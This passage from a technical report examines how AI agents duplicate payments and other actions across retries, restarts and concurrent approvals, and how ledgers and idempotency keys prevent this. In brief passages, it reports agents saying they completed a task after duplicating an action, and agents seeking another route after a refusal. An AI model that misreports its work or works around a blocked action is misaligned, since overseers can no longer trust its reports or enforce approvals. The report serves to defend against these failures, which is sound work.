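The record also stores the session, the task, the program that may carry out the action, and the versions of the policy and tool description. These details limit where the approval can be used, but they aren't part of its identity. If they were, the agent could start a new session and use the same decision to make a second payment.

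Each permitted use is a slot that moves through three states:

1. **Issued.** The manager has approved, and the slot is available.
2. **Prepared.** A worker has claimed the slot. The database makes this change with a conditional write, so a second worker's claim fails. The ledger also computes an idempotency key k from the record's identifier, the slot number and the tool. The worker then sends the payment with this key.
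3. **Committed.** The bank has returned a receipt with the same key, and the ledger has checked it.

A slot in the Prepared state may or may not have led to a payment. If the bank's reply doesn't arrive, the software keeps the slot in Prepared instead of returning it to Issued, and resends the request with the same key.

The manager can withdraw the approval only while the slot is Issued, before a worker claims it. If the accounts agent passes the payment to a helper agent, CapLease reserves part of the original budget for the helper, so the two agents can't both spend that part.

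### Why the payments can't exceed the budget

For one approval, let N_issue be the number of slots that the ledger makes available, N_admit the number that workers claim, and N_effect the number of actions that actually happen outside the system. Xu and colleagues establish a limit in three steps:

- **N_issue ≤ b.** The uniqueness rule allows only one record for the approval, and that record has at most b slots. However many tokens the software sends out, they all refer to these slots.
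- **N_admit ≤ N_issue.** A worker has to claim an Issued slot before it can act, and each slot can leave that state only once.
- **N_effect ≤ N_admit.** Every retry for a slot carries the same key, and the receiver carries out requests with that key only once.

Together, these give

N_effect ≤ N_admit ≤ N_issue ≤ b.

With b = 1, the supplier receives at most one payment from this approval, but may receive none if the worker stops permanently before sending the payment.

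The limit depends on several assumptions, and each can fail:

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| Equivalent calls have the same identity, and different ones don't | The same payment, written another way, gets its own record |
| Information about tools and data sources is correct | The software takes a payment tool for a read-only one and never asks for approval |
| Repeated answers to one card keep the same confirmation event | Two clicks count as two decisions |
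| The ledger survives crashes and never returns to an earlier state | A spent slot becomes available again |
| All workers see changes to the ledger in one agreed order | Two workers claim the same slot |
| The ledger can authenticate users, workers and approvals | Someone raises the budget or poses as the payment service |
| The receiver honours the idempotency key | A retry pays the supplier again |

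Only the last assumption concerns a system the company may not control. If it fails, the ledger still limits how many slots workers can claim, but it can't stop a retry from repeating the action. Xu and colleagues saw duplicate actions when they used a receiver that ignored the key. A company should therefore find out whether its bank supports these keys before it lets software retry a payment.

The assumption about equivalent calls is also hard to meet completely. In a test of 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs of different calls, using 27 high-risk tools, rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent pairs that went unrecognized from 13.9% to 0.9%. No two different calls received the same identity.

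### How often agents ask again

Xu and colleagues also measured how often agents propose an action again when they don't know whether it worked. They used 282 high-risk actions, three model families, four uncertain outcomes and three random seeds, which gives 282 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 10,152 runs. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 of these runs:

| What the agent experienced | Proposed an equivalent action again |
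|---|---:|
| The confirmation got lost | 58.0% |
| The call timed out | 46.0% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31.0% |
| The task passed to another agent or restarted | 24.0% |
| All runs | 39.8% |

The rates for the three model families ranged from 36% to 44%. Single-use tokens stopped every attempt to reuse the old token, but the software issued a new token for each of the 4,036 repeated proposals, while CapLease issued none.

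A second proposal does not necessarily lead to a second payment, and more careful agents may check before they act again. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran 25,930 tests with nine recent models on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. Unlike Xu and colleagues, Li counted actions that actually took effect twice. Most of the tests included an instruction to perform every action exactly once.

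When a service acted but its reply was lost and the request timed out, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of cases. They usually checked whether the action had worked before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18% of cases. So 58% is a poor estimate for a strong model with clear instructions and a reliable way to check.

But when the original request was still on its way, the same six models duplicated the action in 56% of cases. They checked, found nothing, sent the request again, and then both requests took effect. When the network delivered one request twice, the rate was 74%. The agent saw no error in that case, so it had no reason to check. In 90% of the tests with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

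Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests unless the service limits how late they can be. Right after a timeout, the agent can't tell a request that never arrived from one that is still on its way. An agent that always completes the task must eventually resend a lost request, so it will also resend a late one.

Waiting longer before checking helps if the delay has a known limit. When late requests always arrived after 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes got 99% of the tasks exactly right. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even software that waited an hour got only 84% right. When software automatically attached an idempotency key to every action, 94% of the tasks were exactly right, and the average task took a minute and a half. None of the 432 retries that reused a late request's original key caused a duplicate.

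### Why a plain ledger works as well

CapLease gives the worker a signed description of the approval, including the action, budget and expiry. To test whether this description matters, Xu and colleagues also built a *Server Ledger*, which keeps the same record, with the same three states, in the same kind of database. Its worker receives only an authenticated reference to the record and asks the server to check each step.

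The two systems performed equally well in tests on all 282 actions. Neither accepted a spent approval again, let eight simultaneous workers use an approval more than once, or repeated an action after a crash, provided that the receiver honoured the key. This makes sense because a signed description can't show whether someone has already used the approval, so both systems have to look that up in the database.

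The researchers tested four existing defences that lack such a record. Three of them, Progent, PACT and AIRGuard, mainly check whether an agent has the authority to act, and they let through every repeated use in 282 test workflows. The fourth, SUDP, ties a single-use permission to one exact operation. It blocked every reuse of the same permission, but always allowed a new permission for the same decision. These defences may still do their own tasks well, and a ledger alone would not replace them, because it would let through an action that nobody had the right to approve.

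For a company with one approvals database, the plain ledger is the simpler choice. A signed description is useful if separate components need to check an approval's limits before they contact the ledger. Speed is no obstacle, because CapLease's three steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average.

### The $4,800 payment with a lost reply

Suppose the bank pays the supplier at 11:00, but its reply never reaches the company. The table compares what happens with single-use tokens and with the ledger.

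| Time | Single-use tokens | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 09:05 | The manager approves the payment | The manager approves, and the ledger creates one record with one Issued slot |
| 11:00 | The service issues a token, marks it as used and sends the payment. The bank pays, but its reply gets lost | A worker changes the slot to Prepared and sends the payment with key k. The bank pays, but its reply gets lost |
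| 11:01 | The agent sees a timeout and asks again. The approval is still valid, so the service issues a new token | The agent sees a timeout and asks again. The ledger returns the existing record |
| 11:02 | The new token is unused, so the service sends another payment with a new key. The bank pays again | The worker sends the same request with key k. The bank recognizes the key and returns the original receipt |
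| 11:03 | The supplier has $9,600 | The ledger marks the slot as Committed, and the supplier has $4,800 |

Checking the company's own accounts at 11:02 wouldn't have prevented the duplicate, because they didn't yet show the first payment. The bank had a record of that payment, but it could recognize the new request as a retry only by its key.

If the agent asks for the payment again at 11:10, the ledger should return the receipt with a message that the payment is complete. A bare refusal could lead the agent to look for another way to pay. Xu and colleagues tested agents on 100 tasks under attack. The agents safely completed 9 with ordinary refusals, 37 when refusals came with structured feedback, and 55 when they had help making a new plan based on the reason for the refusal.

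### How long the receiver remembers the key

Receivers keep idempotency keys for a limited time. Chargebee, a billing service, recognizes a repeated request for 30 minutes. Stripe, a payment company, may delete keys from the older version of its interface once they are 24 hours old, according to its *Idempotent requests*. Lead Bank keeps them for 48 hours. Once a receiver has discarded a key, it treats a repeated request with that key as new.

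The bank's time limit for keeping a key starts when the company first sends the request, so a weekend spent waiting for the manager doesn't use it up. But if the bank keeps keys for 48 hours and an employee resends Monday's 11:00 payment on Wednesday at noon, the bank will pay again, even though the ledger used the correct key. The ledger should therefore record when the worker first sent the request and block any resend after the bank's limit. After that, someone has to check with the bank whether the payment went through.

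The worker should also save the exact request. Stripe and Lead Bank return an error if a request reuses a key with different parameters. This prevents a changed payment from passing as a retry, but it can also block a legitimate retry if the software adds the current time to the payment's description.

### When the approval counts as spent

The company also has to decide what happens to the approval if the payment fails. According to AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, performing an action exactly once is harder than performing it at most once or at least once. Software can act at most once by sending one request and never retrying, or at least once by resending the request until it gets a confirmation.

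*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about what agents may do, takes the at-most-once approach. An approval for an exact call is used up as soon as the software starts the call, even if the tool then fails. The manager would have to approve the payment again after a simple network fault, but no automatic retry could pay the supplier twice.

CapLease also takes the slot before it sends the payment, but lets the worker retry with the same key. This saves the manager a second decision and is safe as long as the bank honours the key. If the bank doesn't, Agenra's rule is better. The software should then show the payment as "unknown" after a lost reply and ask someone to check the bank account. It shouldn't offer the manager a new approval card until that person knows whether the payment went through, because a new approval would allow a second payment.

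### Two payments that look identical

Sometimes the company intends to make the same payment twice. If it pays invoice 1182 in two instalments of $4,800, both payments have the same payee, account, amount and invoice number, so they have the same digest.

Software that recognizes duplicates by their content may drop the second instalment. In *Agent-First Tool API*, the system computes the idempotency key from selected arguments and, by default, returns the saved result if the key appears again within 24 hours. If the manager approved both instalments on Monday, the agent would receive the first payment's receipt twice and report that it had paid both.

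*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a key computed from the agent, the kind of action, its content and a time period. Including the period separates payments made in different periods, but it can also block a legitimate payment or allow a duplicate. With one-hour periods, identical instalments at 11:05 and 11:20 would get the same key, so the bank would make only one payment. If the software sent a payment at 11:59 and computed the key again for a retry at 12:01, the keys would differ and the bank could pay twice. Saving the original key for the retry prevents the duplicate payment, but the two instalments would still share a key.

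CapLease can separate the instalments because its records depend on the decision as well as the action. Two approval cards produce two confirmation events, which create two records with different keys. The manager can also approve both instalments on one card with a budget of 2, and each slot then gets its own key.

This works only if the manager knows that the second card is for another payment. If a reply is lost, the agent may request the first instalment again. If the software shows this request as an ordinary new card, the manager may mistake it for a reminder and click "approve". The ledger would then record two genuine decisions and allow two payments.

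To avoid this, the software should look for earlier approvals of the same action before it creates a card. If one is still in the Prepared state, the software should settle that payment first. If one is complete, the card should show a message such as "You approved an identical payment at 09:05, and the bank has confirmed it. Approve another $4,800?" Including an instalment number in the arguments is even better, because the manager and the supplier can then tell the payments apart, and the ledger can record them separately.

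## Keeping a restart from repeating finished actions

If the worker's process crashes just after the bank pays invoice 1182, the latest checkpoint still shows the invoice as unpaid. Restoring that checkpoint doesn't reverse the payment, so the resumed run may pay the supplier again.

### Output that nobody can take back

This problem is much older than AI agents. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, calls it the *output commit problem* and gives the examples of a printer, which can't unprint a character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has paid out. Before a program sends anything to the outside world, it has to make sure that the state it is sending from can be recovered after any later failure. Similarly, the software should save input such as the manager's answer before acting on it, because it can't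 count on the manager to answer again after a crash.

*A Survey on the Evolution of Stream Processing Systems* (2020) describes the same goal, for programs that process continuous data, as providing output exactly once.

The worker should therefore save the approved request to pay the supplier before contacting the bank. After a crash, the saved request shows that the payment may have gone out, but not whether the bank made it.

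Changing the order of the steps doesn't remove this uncertainty. If the worker pays first and then records the payment, a crash in between can cause a second payment. If it records the invoice as paid first, a crash can leave the supplier unpaid. Wu and colleagues tried both orders in 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the two steps. Acting first led to a repeated or missing action in 90 workflows, and recording first did so in 93. Because the interruption always came at the worst moment, these figures don't measure how often such failures happen in practice.

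### Where LangGraph runs code again

A program can repeat an action even without a crash. LangGraph restarts a paused node from its first line, so everything before the pause runs again. Suppose a developer puts the whole payment in one node:

```python
def approve_and_pay(state):
    reserve_funds(4800)                      # runs on Friday and again on Monday
    answer = interrupt("Pay supplier 207?")  # the run pauses here
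    if answer == "approve":
        pay_invoice("1182")
        fetch_receipt("1182")                # if this fails, a retry can pay again
```

On Friday the node sets aside $4,800 and pauses. On Monday it starts again from the beginning and sets aside another $4,800 before it receives the manager's answer.

A loop that repeats the question until it gets a valid answer makes this worse, because each answer restarts the node. If the manager gives two invalid answers and then a valid one, the node runs four times and sets aside $19,200. LangChain advises developers to ask only once per node and to send the run back to the node if the answer is invalid. If a node calls a smaller graph that pauses, LangGraph restarts the calling node as well as the paused one.

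In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a developer asks whether a node can detect that it is resuming. LangGraph has an internal flag for this, but it also turns on when the framework retries a failed step, so the developer considers it unsuitable for production code. The alternative is to put the earlier work in one node and the pause in the next.

The accounts agent should therefore have separate nodes for reserving the money, asking the manager, paying and fetching the receipt. Combining the last two can cause a double payment, as Wu and colleagues demonstrated with a workflow that paid an invoice and requested the receipt in the same node. The payment succeeded but the receipt request failed, so LangGraph had no checkpoint from after the payment. It ran the node again, and the bank accepted a second payment because the repeated payment request had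 no stable key.

Splitting the nodes helps only if LangGraph saves a checkpoint after each one, which it doesn't do in "exit" mode. Even with those checkpoints, the process can crash after the bank pays but before the payment node finishes.

### When the agent writes the request again

The bank can recognize a repeated payment only if both requests carry the same idempotency key. As Elnozahy and colleagues explain, recovery methods that replay a log assume that the software has recorded every event whose outcome might vary. An agent breaks this assumption if it restarts from a checkpoint saved before the model wrote the payment request and the software didn't record the model's output. The model then writes a new request, perhaps with a new reference number, and the bank treats it as a new payment.

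*ACRFence*, published by Zheng and colleagues in March 2026, tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, running on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. A simulated bank detected duplicate payments by their reference numbers. The software saved a checkpoint after the agent verified the payment details but before it sent the money. When the software restored that checkpoint after the payment, the agent made a duplicate payment in all ten trials, compared with none in ten trials without a restore.

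Making the model always choose the most likely next word doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output. An ordinary program would have the same fault if it created a random reference number after its checkpoint, but a language model may also reword the payment's description or change another field, so even a key computed from the whole request can differ.

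The experiment used one model, simulated services and only ten trials per condition, so it can't show how often restored agents repeat payments in practice. Losing the conversation probably matters a great deal, because restoring an earlier checkpoint removes the first attempt from it, so the agent no longer has a key to copy. In Li's tests, the first attempt was still in the conversation when the agent tried again. When a late request already had a key, agents almost always reused it. They created a new key in only two retries, both of which caused duplicates. In another 56 retries, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these caused duplicates.

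Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found at least 45 reports of problems with tools' outside effects, including at least one for every framework. LangGraph had at least eight, some involving tools that ran again on resume. CrewAI users reported repeated emails, and users of n8n, a workflow tool, reported repeated charges. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. The counts aren't failure rates, since widely used frameworks attract more reports. Some reports also concern faults other than repeated actions, such as an undo function in the code editor Cursor that also reversed other agents' work.

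### Spent approvals that return with the checkpoint

A rollback can also restore an approval that the agent has already used. *ACRFence* gives the example of a manager who approves the deletion of one customer's data by issuing a single-use token. After the deletion, someone rolls the run back to just after the approval. The restored state contains the token but no record of its use, so the agent could use it to delete another customer's data.

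The service accepted the spent token in both trials when it checked only the token's signature, but refused every attempt when it kept its own list of used tokens. Two trials are very few, but more would probably not have changed the outcome, because a signature check gives the same result each time. Tying the token to one customer would have prevented the second deletion, but a payment token tied this way could still be used to pay the same invoice twice.

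The list of used tokens needs protection from rollback too. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys. In the report, someone used a single-use token to create a snapshot. When they restored the snapshot, the token reappeared and nobody could revoke it.

### What each remedy needs from the receiving service

| Remedy | What the software does | What the service must provide |
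|---|---|---|
| One effect per step | Saves a checkpoint after each outside action | Nothing |
| A saved key | Creates the key before the first call and reuses it after a restart | Recognition of the key for long enough |
| A recorded result | Returns the saved receipt instead of calling again | A receipt that arrived before the crash |
| A new branch | Treats a changed action as a new proposal with its own approval | Nothing |
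| A query | Asks whether the action took place | A complete lookup and a limit on how late a request can take effect |
| Compensation | Reverses a duplicate | A way to reverse the action |

**The saved key.** The software, not the model, should create the key and save it in the ledger with the exact request. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* gives similar advice for applications that retry after a restart. Stripe's library can create keys automatically, but a restarted program has to supply the original key itself. Li suggests that the software also replace any key the model writes into a retry.

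*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), a draft internet standard, warns that a client can't assume a service will honour its key without knowing the service's rules. It requires services to publish those rules, including when keys expire.

Automatic retries without keys can do more harm than good. In Li's tests, software that silently repeated failed calls reduced the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%.

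**How long the key must last.** The service has to keep the key until the software has recovered from the crash. Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, calculates how old a payment can be when a restarted program processes it again. In slightly simplified form, this is

H = c + d + r + δ(d + r),

where c is the time between checkpoints, d the longest expected outage and r the restart delay. The last term is the time needed to work through the backlog, and δ = 1 means that this takes as long as the outage and restart together. With c = 1 minute, d = 45 minutes and r = 30 seconds, H is 92 minutes. A key that lasts 24 hours is long enough, but one that Chargebee keeps for 30 minutes isn't.

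Sharma tested the idea by killing payment programs and restarting them after a delay. All 16 selected tests gave the predicted result. The simulated payment service charged a second time when a key had expired during the outage, but not when the service never discarded keys. If the accounts agent's worker crashes on Friday at 17:00 and nobody restarts it until Monday at 09:00, the outage alone lasts 64 hours, which is longer than the 48 hours for which Lead Bank keeps keys.

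Zheng and colleagues propose software that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every action that can't be undone. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. If only details such as the reference number have changed, the software returns the recorded result instead of calling the service again. If the recipient or amount has changed, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run. It also warns the agent when a call would reuse a spent credential.

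However, they didn't implement this defence, so nobody has measured how well it works. They acknowledge that the model could misclassify a call and that an attacker could mislead it. For a payment tool with known fields, ordinary code can compare the payee, account, amount and invoice number, which is simpler and more reliable. A model may be useful for tools whose fields nobody has described in advance.

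**Queries.** An empty lookup can mislead when a request arrives late or, as *RetryBench* (2026) points out, when the action is complete but not yet visible. In Li's tests, some agents checked before resending a request whose reply they had lost. They caused duplicates in 13.4% of cases when the lookup could lag behind the service, compared with 0.8% when it was always up to date.

An unreliable lookup can be worse than none. Among the six strongest models, agents caused duplicates in 28% to 31% of cases when they could look up an action that had no key. When the service offered no lookup, they caused duplicates in only 13% of cases and asked a human operator in 87%. A promise that the software would check also led one model to ask the operator about late requests less often, and its duplicate rate for those requests rose from 50% to 71%.

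**Compensation.** If the supplier receives $9,600 instead of $4,800, the company can ask for the extra $4,800 back. But the supplier may refuse or take weeks, and the company has less cash in the meantime. Li likewise counts a refunded duplicate as a duplicate, because the customer still paid twice at first.

The reversal must also be safe to repeat. In Li's simulated billing service, a second attempt to refund the same charge returns an error, so a retry does no harm. If the company could reverse a payment only by creating a new one in the other direction, it would need another idempotency key for that new payment. The software should identify the duplicate payment by the duplicate's transaction number so that it doesn't reverse the original as well.

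### A crash before, during and after the payment

For the supplier's payment, the worker combines several of these remedies:

1. It saves the exact request and key k in the ledger, and marks the payment as Prepared.
2. It sends the request with key k to the bank.
3. It saves the bank's receipt in the ledger and marks the payment as Committed.
4. It saves a checkpoint in which invoice 1182 is paid.

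The correct recovery depends on when the process crashes:

| When the process crashes | Ledger | Bank | Recovery with a key | Recovery without a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 is complete | Issued | Hasn't paid | Check the approval again and start at step 1 | The same |
| Between steps 1 and 2 | Prepared | Hasn't paid | Resend the saved request with k | Find out whether the bank paid |
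| While the request is on its way | Prepared | May still pay | Resend the saved request with k | Find out whether the bank paid |
| After the bank pays, before step 3 is complete | Prepared | Has paid | Resend with k and receive the original receipt | Find out whether the bank paid |
| Between steps 3 and 4 | Committed | Has paid | Use the saved receipt and continue at step 4 | The same |

The restarted worker can't distinguish the three cases marked Prepared, because the ledger contains the same information in each. If the request has a key, the worker doesn't need to distinguish them, since resending the same request is safe in all three.

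The resent request may be the first to reach the bank, so the worker should check that the payment is still allowed before resending it. If it isn't, for example because the supplier has changed accounts or the manager's approval has expired, the worker should find out what happened to the original request without sending it again.

A bank that supports keys may reply that it is still working on the first request. Jena and Dalal's draft and Stripe both use error 409 for this reply. The worker should then wait and retry with the same key, because a new key could start a second payment.

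An internal error from the service, such as code 500, doesn't prove that the payment failed. The older version of Stripe's interface saves this error and returns it for every retry with the same key, so the worker has to look up the payment or wait for a notification from Stripe. Either is easier if the original request included the company's own identifiers, such as the run and invoice numbers. According to Stripe, the newer version tries to complete the failed work when it receives the retry, and it recognizes keys for 30 days.

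If the result is still unknown after 24 hours, Stripe tells users of the older version not to retry with either the old key or a new one until they know what happened.

If the bank doesn't support keys, the worker must search the bank's records for the company's own payment reference before resending a Prepared payment. If it finds the payment, it can save the transaction number as the receipt and continue.

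If it finds nothing, it has to wait until an empty result is conclusive. Suppose the worker sent the request at time t₀, the bank guarantees that no request takes effect more than Δ later, and completed payments appear in its records within λ. Li shows that the worker can rely on a lookup made after

t₀ + Δ + λ.

With t₀ = 11:00, Δ = 10 minutes and λ = 2 minutes, the worker can't tell from an empty result at 11:05 whether the payment happened. An empty result after 11:12 means it didn't, so the worker can check the approval again and start a new attempt. If the crash erased the exact sending time, the worker should count from the latest time it could have sent the request.

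An agent that waits only for the records to update before resending a request can still duplicate the action. In Li's tests, 123 agents waited at least a minute before resending a late request, and all of them caused duplicates. Nearly all had allowed for the delay in the records but not for the delay of the request itself.

Only one worker should handle the recovery. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* warns that without keys, two workers can each check, find nothing and then act. The ledger can prevent this by letting only one worker claim the recovery and recording the new attempt before that worker sends it.

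Many services don't publish a limit on how late a request can take effect. Without such a limit, the payment stays "unknown" until someone in the accounts department gets the bank to confirm it or cancel the original request. This may delay the supplier's money by a day, but that is usually better than trying to recover a duplicate payment of $4,800. The company may prefer to resend a reminder email, because a duplicate does little harm.

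## Testing pause and resume, and keeping a record

A simple test of the supplier's payment might pause the agent, approve the request and check that a simulated bank receives $4,800 once. This wouldn't cover two servers receiving the approval at the same time, or a process crashing halfway through. To test such cases, the company first has to define a correct resume.

### Six properties of a correct resume

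Khan proposes a definition called the *resume contract*, which has six properties:

| Property | Meaning | Test for the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from the state it last saved | Stop the process after the agent reads the invoice, restart it and compare the two states |
| Effect exactly-once | A restart doesn't repeat an action | Stop the process after the payment, restart it and count the payments at the bank |
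| Fork determinism | If someone deliberately starts two branches from one pause, each follows its own answer | Answer "approve" in one branch and "reject" in the other |
| Checkpoint validity | The software refuses to save state that breaks its declared format | Try to save a payment without an amount |
| Consume-once | At most one resume uses an approval, and a repeated answer does nothing | Send the approval twice, first in sequence and then at the same moment |
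| Recovery determinism | The same saved data always leads to the same choice of steps to repeat | Copy the database after a crash and restart the run from each copy |

Software that refused every resume would never break these rules, so Khan also requires that a run eventually finishes.

### What the model proves

Khan wrote the contract in TLA+, a language that describes a system as states and the steps between them. A program called a model checker then examined every state the model could reach. A version with three tasks had 59 distinct states, and one with ten tasks had 7.4 million. None of these states broke any of the six properties. A separate computer-checked proof covers any number of tasks, answers and crashes.

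Khan also added faults to the model. One restarts the run from its first task after a crash. With this fault, the checker found a repeated action within four states, and the fault also broke prefix continuation and consume-once. Other versions of the model show that any one of five properties can fail while all the others hold. The sixth, consume-once, can also partly fail on its own, because two resumes can use one approval without repeating the action. So a company can't skip a test just because the others passed.

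These proofs apply to Khan's reference design, not to LangGraph or any other product. The basic model also treats using an approval as an indivisible step, so two processes can never use the same approval at the same time. This can happen in LangGraph, and Khan needed a second model to represent the fault.

### What the frameworks did

Khan tested five frameworks with fixed Python functions in place of a language model, so the results didn't depend on what a model happened to write. Two of the five, LlamaIndex Workflows and AutoGen AgentChat, don't appear earlier in this report. The table combines the results for the features Khan tested in each framework.

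| Property | LangGraph | LlamaIndex Workflows | CrewAI | pydantic-graph | AutoGen AgentChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | 1.2.9 | 2.22.2 | 1.15.2 | 1.107.1 | 0.7.5 |
| Prefix continuation | Holds after an answer | Depends on the pattern | Fails | Holds | Not tested |
| Effect exactly-once | Fails after a crash | Depends on the pattern | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Fork determinism | Fails | Holds | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
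| Checkpoint validity | Fails | Holds | Not tested | Holds | Holds |
| Consume-once | Fails for simultaneous answers | Holds | Not tested | Holds | Holds |
| Recovery determinism | Holds | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Khan sent simultaneous answers only to LangGraph, so the other frameworks' results for consume-once don't cover that case.

CrewAI's behaviour differed most from its documentation. CrewAI's *Checkpointing* says that a restored run resumes "without re-running completed work", although it marks the feature as an early release. In Khan's test, CrewAI ran a finished step again. Its final state still contained the correct total because the framework had rebuilt the state from its initial values. The repetition appeared only in a separate ledger, which counted actions outside the framework. If that step had paid the supplier, CrewAI's state would have looked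 right while $9,600 left the account. None of the entries for CrewAI's later releases, up to 1.15.20, mentions a fix.

LangGraph's documentation also says that a resumed run doesn't repeat successful nodes. That was true when Khan resumed a run with a person's answer, but not when Khan killed the process. In a workflow with two tasks, LangGraph wrote to storage five times. Killing the process after any of the first four writes caused LangGraph to repeat finished work.

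LlamaIndex's results depended on how the developer wrote the pause. Nothing ran twice when one step asked the question and another received the answer, but with the `wait_for_event` function, the code before the wait ran again, as the documentation had warned. LlamaIndex's *durable workflows* explains that finished steps don't run again, but a step still running when the application saved the state restarts from the beginning. It also warns that a saved copy covers only the work done before the save, so an application that has to survive crashes must keep saving during the run.

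pydantic-graph passed partly because it sometimes didn't resume at all. After a crash inside a step, it refused to load the file it had written, so it repeated nothing but also finished nothing. Version 2 removes this way of saving runs. AutoGen rejected altered state with a clear error, but it leaves storage to the application.

When Khan killed a process that was waiting for human approval, all three frameworks that support such waits kept the request and later ran the action once.

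### When several processes answer at once

In the basic concurrency test, two processes shared a LangGraph database and simultaneously resumed one paused run with the same answer. The approved action ran twice in each of the ten repetitions, and neither process reported an error. LangGraph's saved state showed only one branch afterwards, so this duplicate, too, was visible only in the outside ledger.

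Khan then varied the number of processes k (2, 3, 4, 8 or 16), the spread of their arrival times (0, 1, 5 or 25 milliseconds) and the database (SQLite or PostgreSQL), and ran each of the 40 configurations ten times. A correct system would have performed 400 actions, one per run. LangGraph performed 2,628, close to the 2,640 expected if every process had acted. In 36 of the 40 configurations, the action ran k times in every repetition. With 16 processes arriving together, one approval caused 16 actions each time. Many duplicates also occurred on a computer with a single processor core, so duplication can happen even when the processes don't run in parallel.

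The fault comes from the order of LangGraph's operations. A process finds the pause unanswered in the database and runs the approved step, but LangGraph permanently records that the answer was used only when the step ends. Until then, any other process that reads the database also finds the pause unanswered and can run the step again, so a slow step leaves more time for a duplicate.

To measure this, Khan gave the step a fixed duration and spaced the arrivals of four processes further apart. The table shows the average share of processes that performed the action when using SQLite. The correct share is 25%, or one process in four.

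| Duration of the step | All arrive together | Within 0.1 s | Within 0.5 s | Within 1 s | Within 3 s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No added time | 100% | 40% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| 0.5 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 38% |
| 2 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

If the payment step waits ten seconds for the bank, a second click in that time can start another payment. Moving slow work to a later step shortens this period but doesn't remove it.

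Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in the shared database before it runs the step. The claim is a row with a unique key made from the run and the checkpoint, so the database accepts only one claim for each checkpoint in a run. With this repair, the action ran once in each of ten repetitions on each database, and once in each of ten repetitions with the two processes on separate machines. The process whose claim was rejected received an error before it could run the approved step.

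The claim has to happen before the approved step starts. Khan first put it where LangGraph saves the answer, but LangGraph saves the answer in the background while the approved step is running, so the losing process received its error after it had performed the action. The repair worked once Khan moved the claim to the point where LangGraph reads the checkpoint.

However, LangGraph uses the same read when an application is only displaying a run. A dashboard showing the paused payment could take the claim, and the manager's approval would then fail. Khan's software package, REMIT, therefore leaves the claim off by default and lets applications mark a read as inspection only. Khan didn't test the repair during a network failure between the machines.

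A process can also crash just after taking the claim. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes a similar one-use right to perform an approved action, and that right is used up after such a crash. Someone then has to find out whether the payment went through, as with Agenra, whereas CapLease lets the worker retry with the same key.

*Faramesh* also uses an atomic claim. In its test, 64 workers sent a million copies of one request, and the action never ran twice. But at most 64 copies could be in progress at once, so most arrived after the system had made its decision. The test is therefore much weaker evidence than a million separate races would be.

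### A repeated answer or a new branch

Suppose the server receives "approve" twice for the same pause. The second message may be an automatic retry, which should do nothing, or it may come from an operator who has gone back to the pause to start another branch with the same answer.

If both messages contain the same run, checkpoint and answer, the server can't distinguish these cases. Khan proves that no rule can handle both correctly. A fixed rule treats them alike, so it gets one wrong, and a random choice would be wrong at least half the time in one of them. The message therefore needs an explicit marker, such as a "new branch" flag or a request identifier that stays the same across retries.

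LangGraph can act on an earlier answer even when the new one differs. Khan answered a pause with "true", returned to the same checkpoint and answered "false". LangGraph saved the second answer but acted on the first. In a version of this test with two Claude models, the fault occurred in all 80 runs. A user on LangChain's forum describes the same problem in *How to time travel to before interrupt and resume*. Someone suggested in reply that each answer be linked to the identifier of its pause, but Khan tried this on version 1.2.9 and it failed in the same way.

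Later releases may have changed this. LangChain lists LangGraph 1.1.0 as fixing the reuse of old answers in replays, yet Khan still found the fault in version 1.2.9. According to Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 1.2.20, released on 5 November after Khan's tests, gives each pause within a task its own identifier and adds a strict mode that rejects outdated answers. The November notes, which run to version 1.2.24, don't mention a way for one process to claim a pause when two answers arrive at once. Strict mode may not prevent those duplicates, because two processes can both read the pause before either answer is out of date.

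DBOS, a workflow engine that saves each step's result in a database, provides both kinds of marker. It has a separate command for starting a branch and accepts an idempotency key with each answer. It passed all of Khan's tests, though these sent duplicate answers only one after another. DBOS took 2.9 to 5.0 times as long as LangGraph to act on an answer, but the difference hardly matters after a 64-hour wait.

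Under Khan's contract, each deliberate branch may perform the action once, so an operator who starts a second branch could pay the supplier again. For payments, the company should therefore require a new approval for each branch.

### A record of what happened

If the supplier reports two payments, someone has to find the step that went wrong, which many logs make difficult. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which agent logs rarely included approvals and never included times.

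Their own design writes a record whenever state moves between the conversation, its stored history, long-term memory and the outside world. This includes compaction, rollback and the transfer of a task to another agent. Each record has six groups of fields, filled in here for the supplier's payment:

| Group | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Type of transfer, step, session, time and the previous record's digest | Payment action in run 5531, Monday 11:00 |
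| Authority | Who acted, who is responsible, the approval and its number of uses | Payment worker, manager's approval, first use |
| Input | Identifiers, digests, and labels for trust and confidentiality | Supplier register entry and invoice 1182 |
| Output | The same details for the result, with a pointer to the full text | Payment request and bank receipt |
| Checks | Results, whether code or a model made each check, and active constraints | Account matches; no email before the bank confirms |
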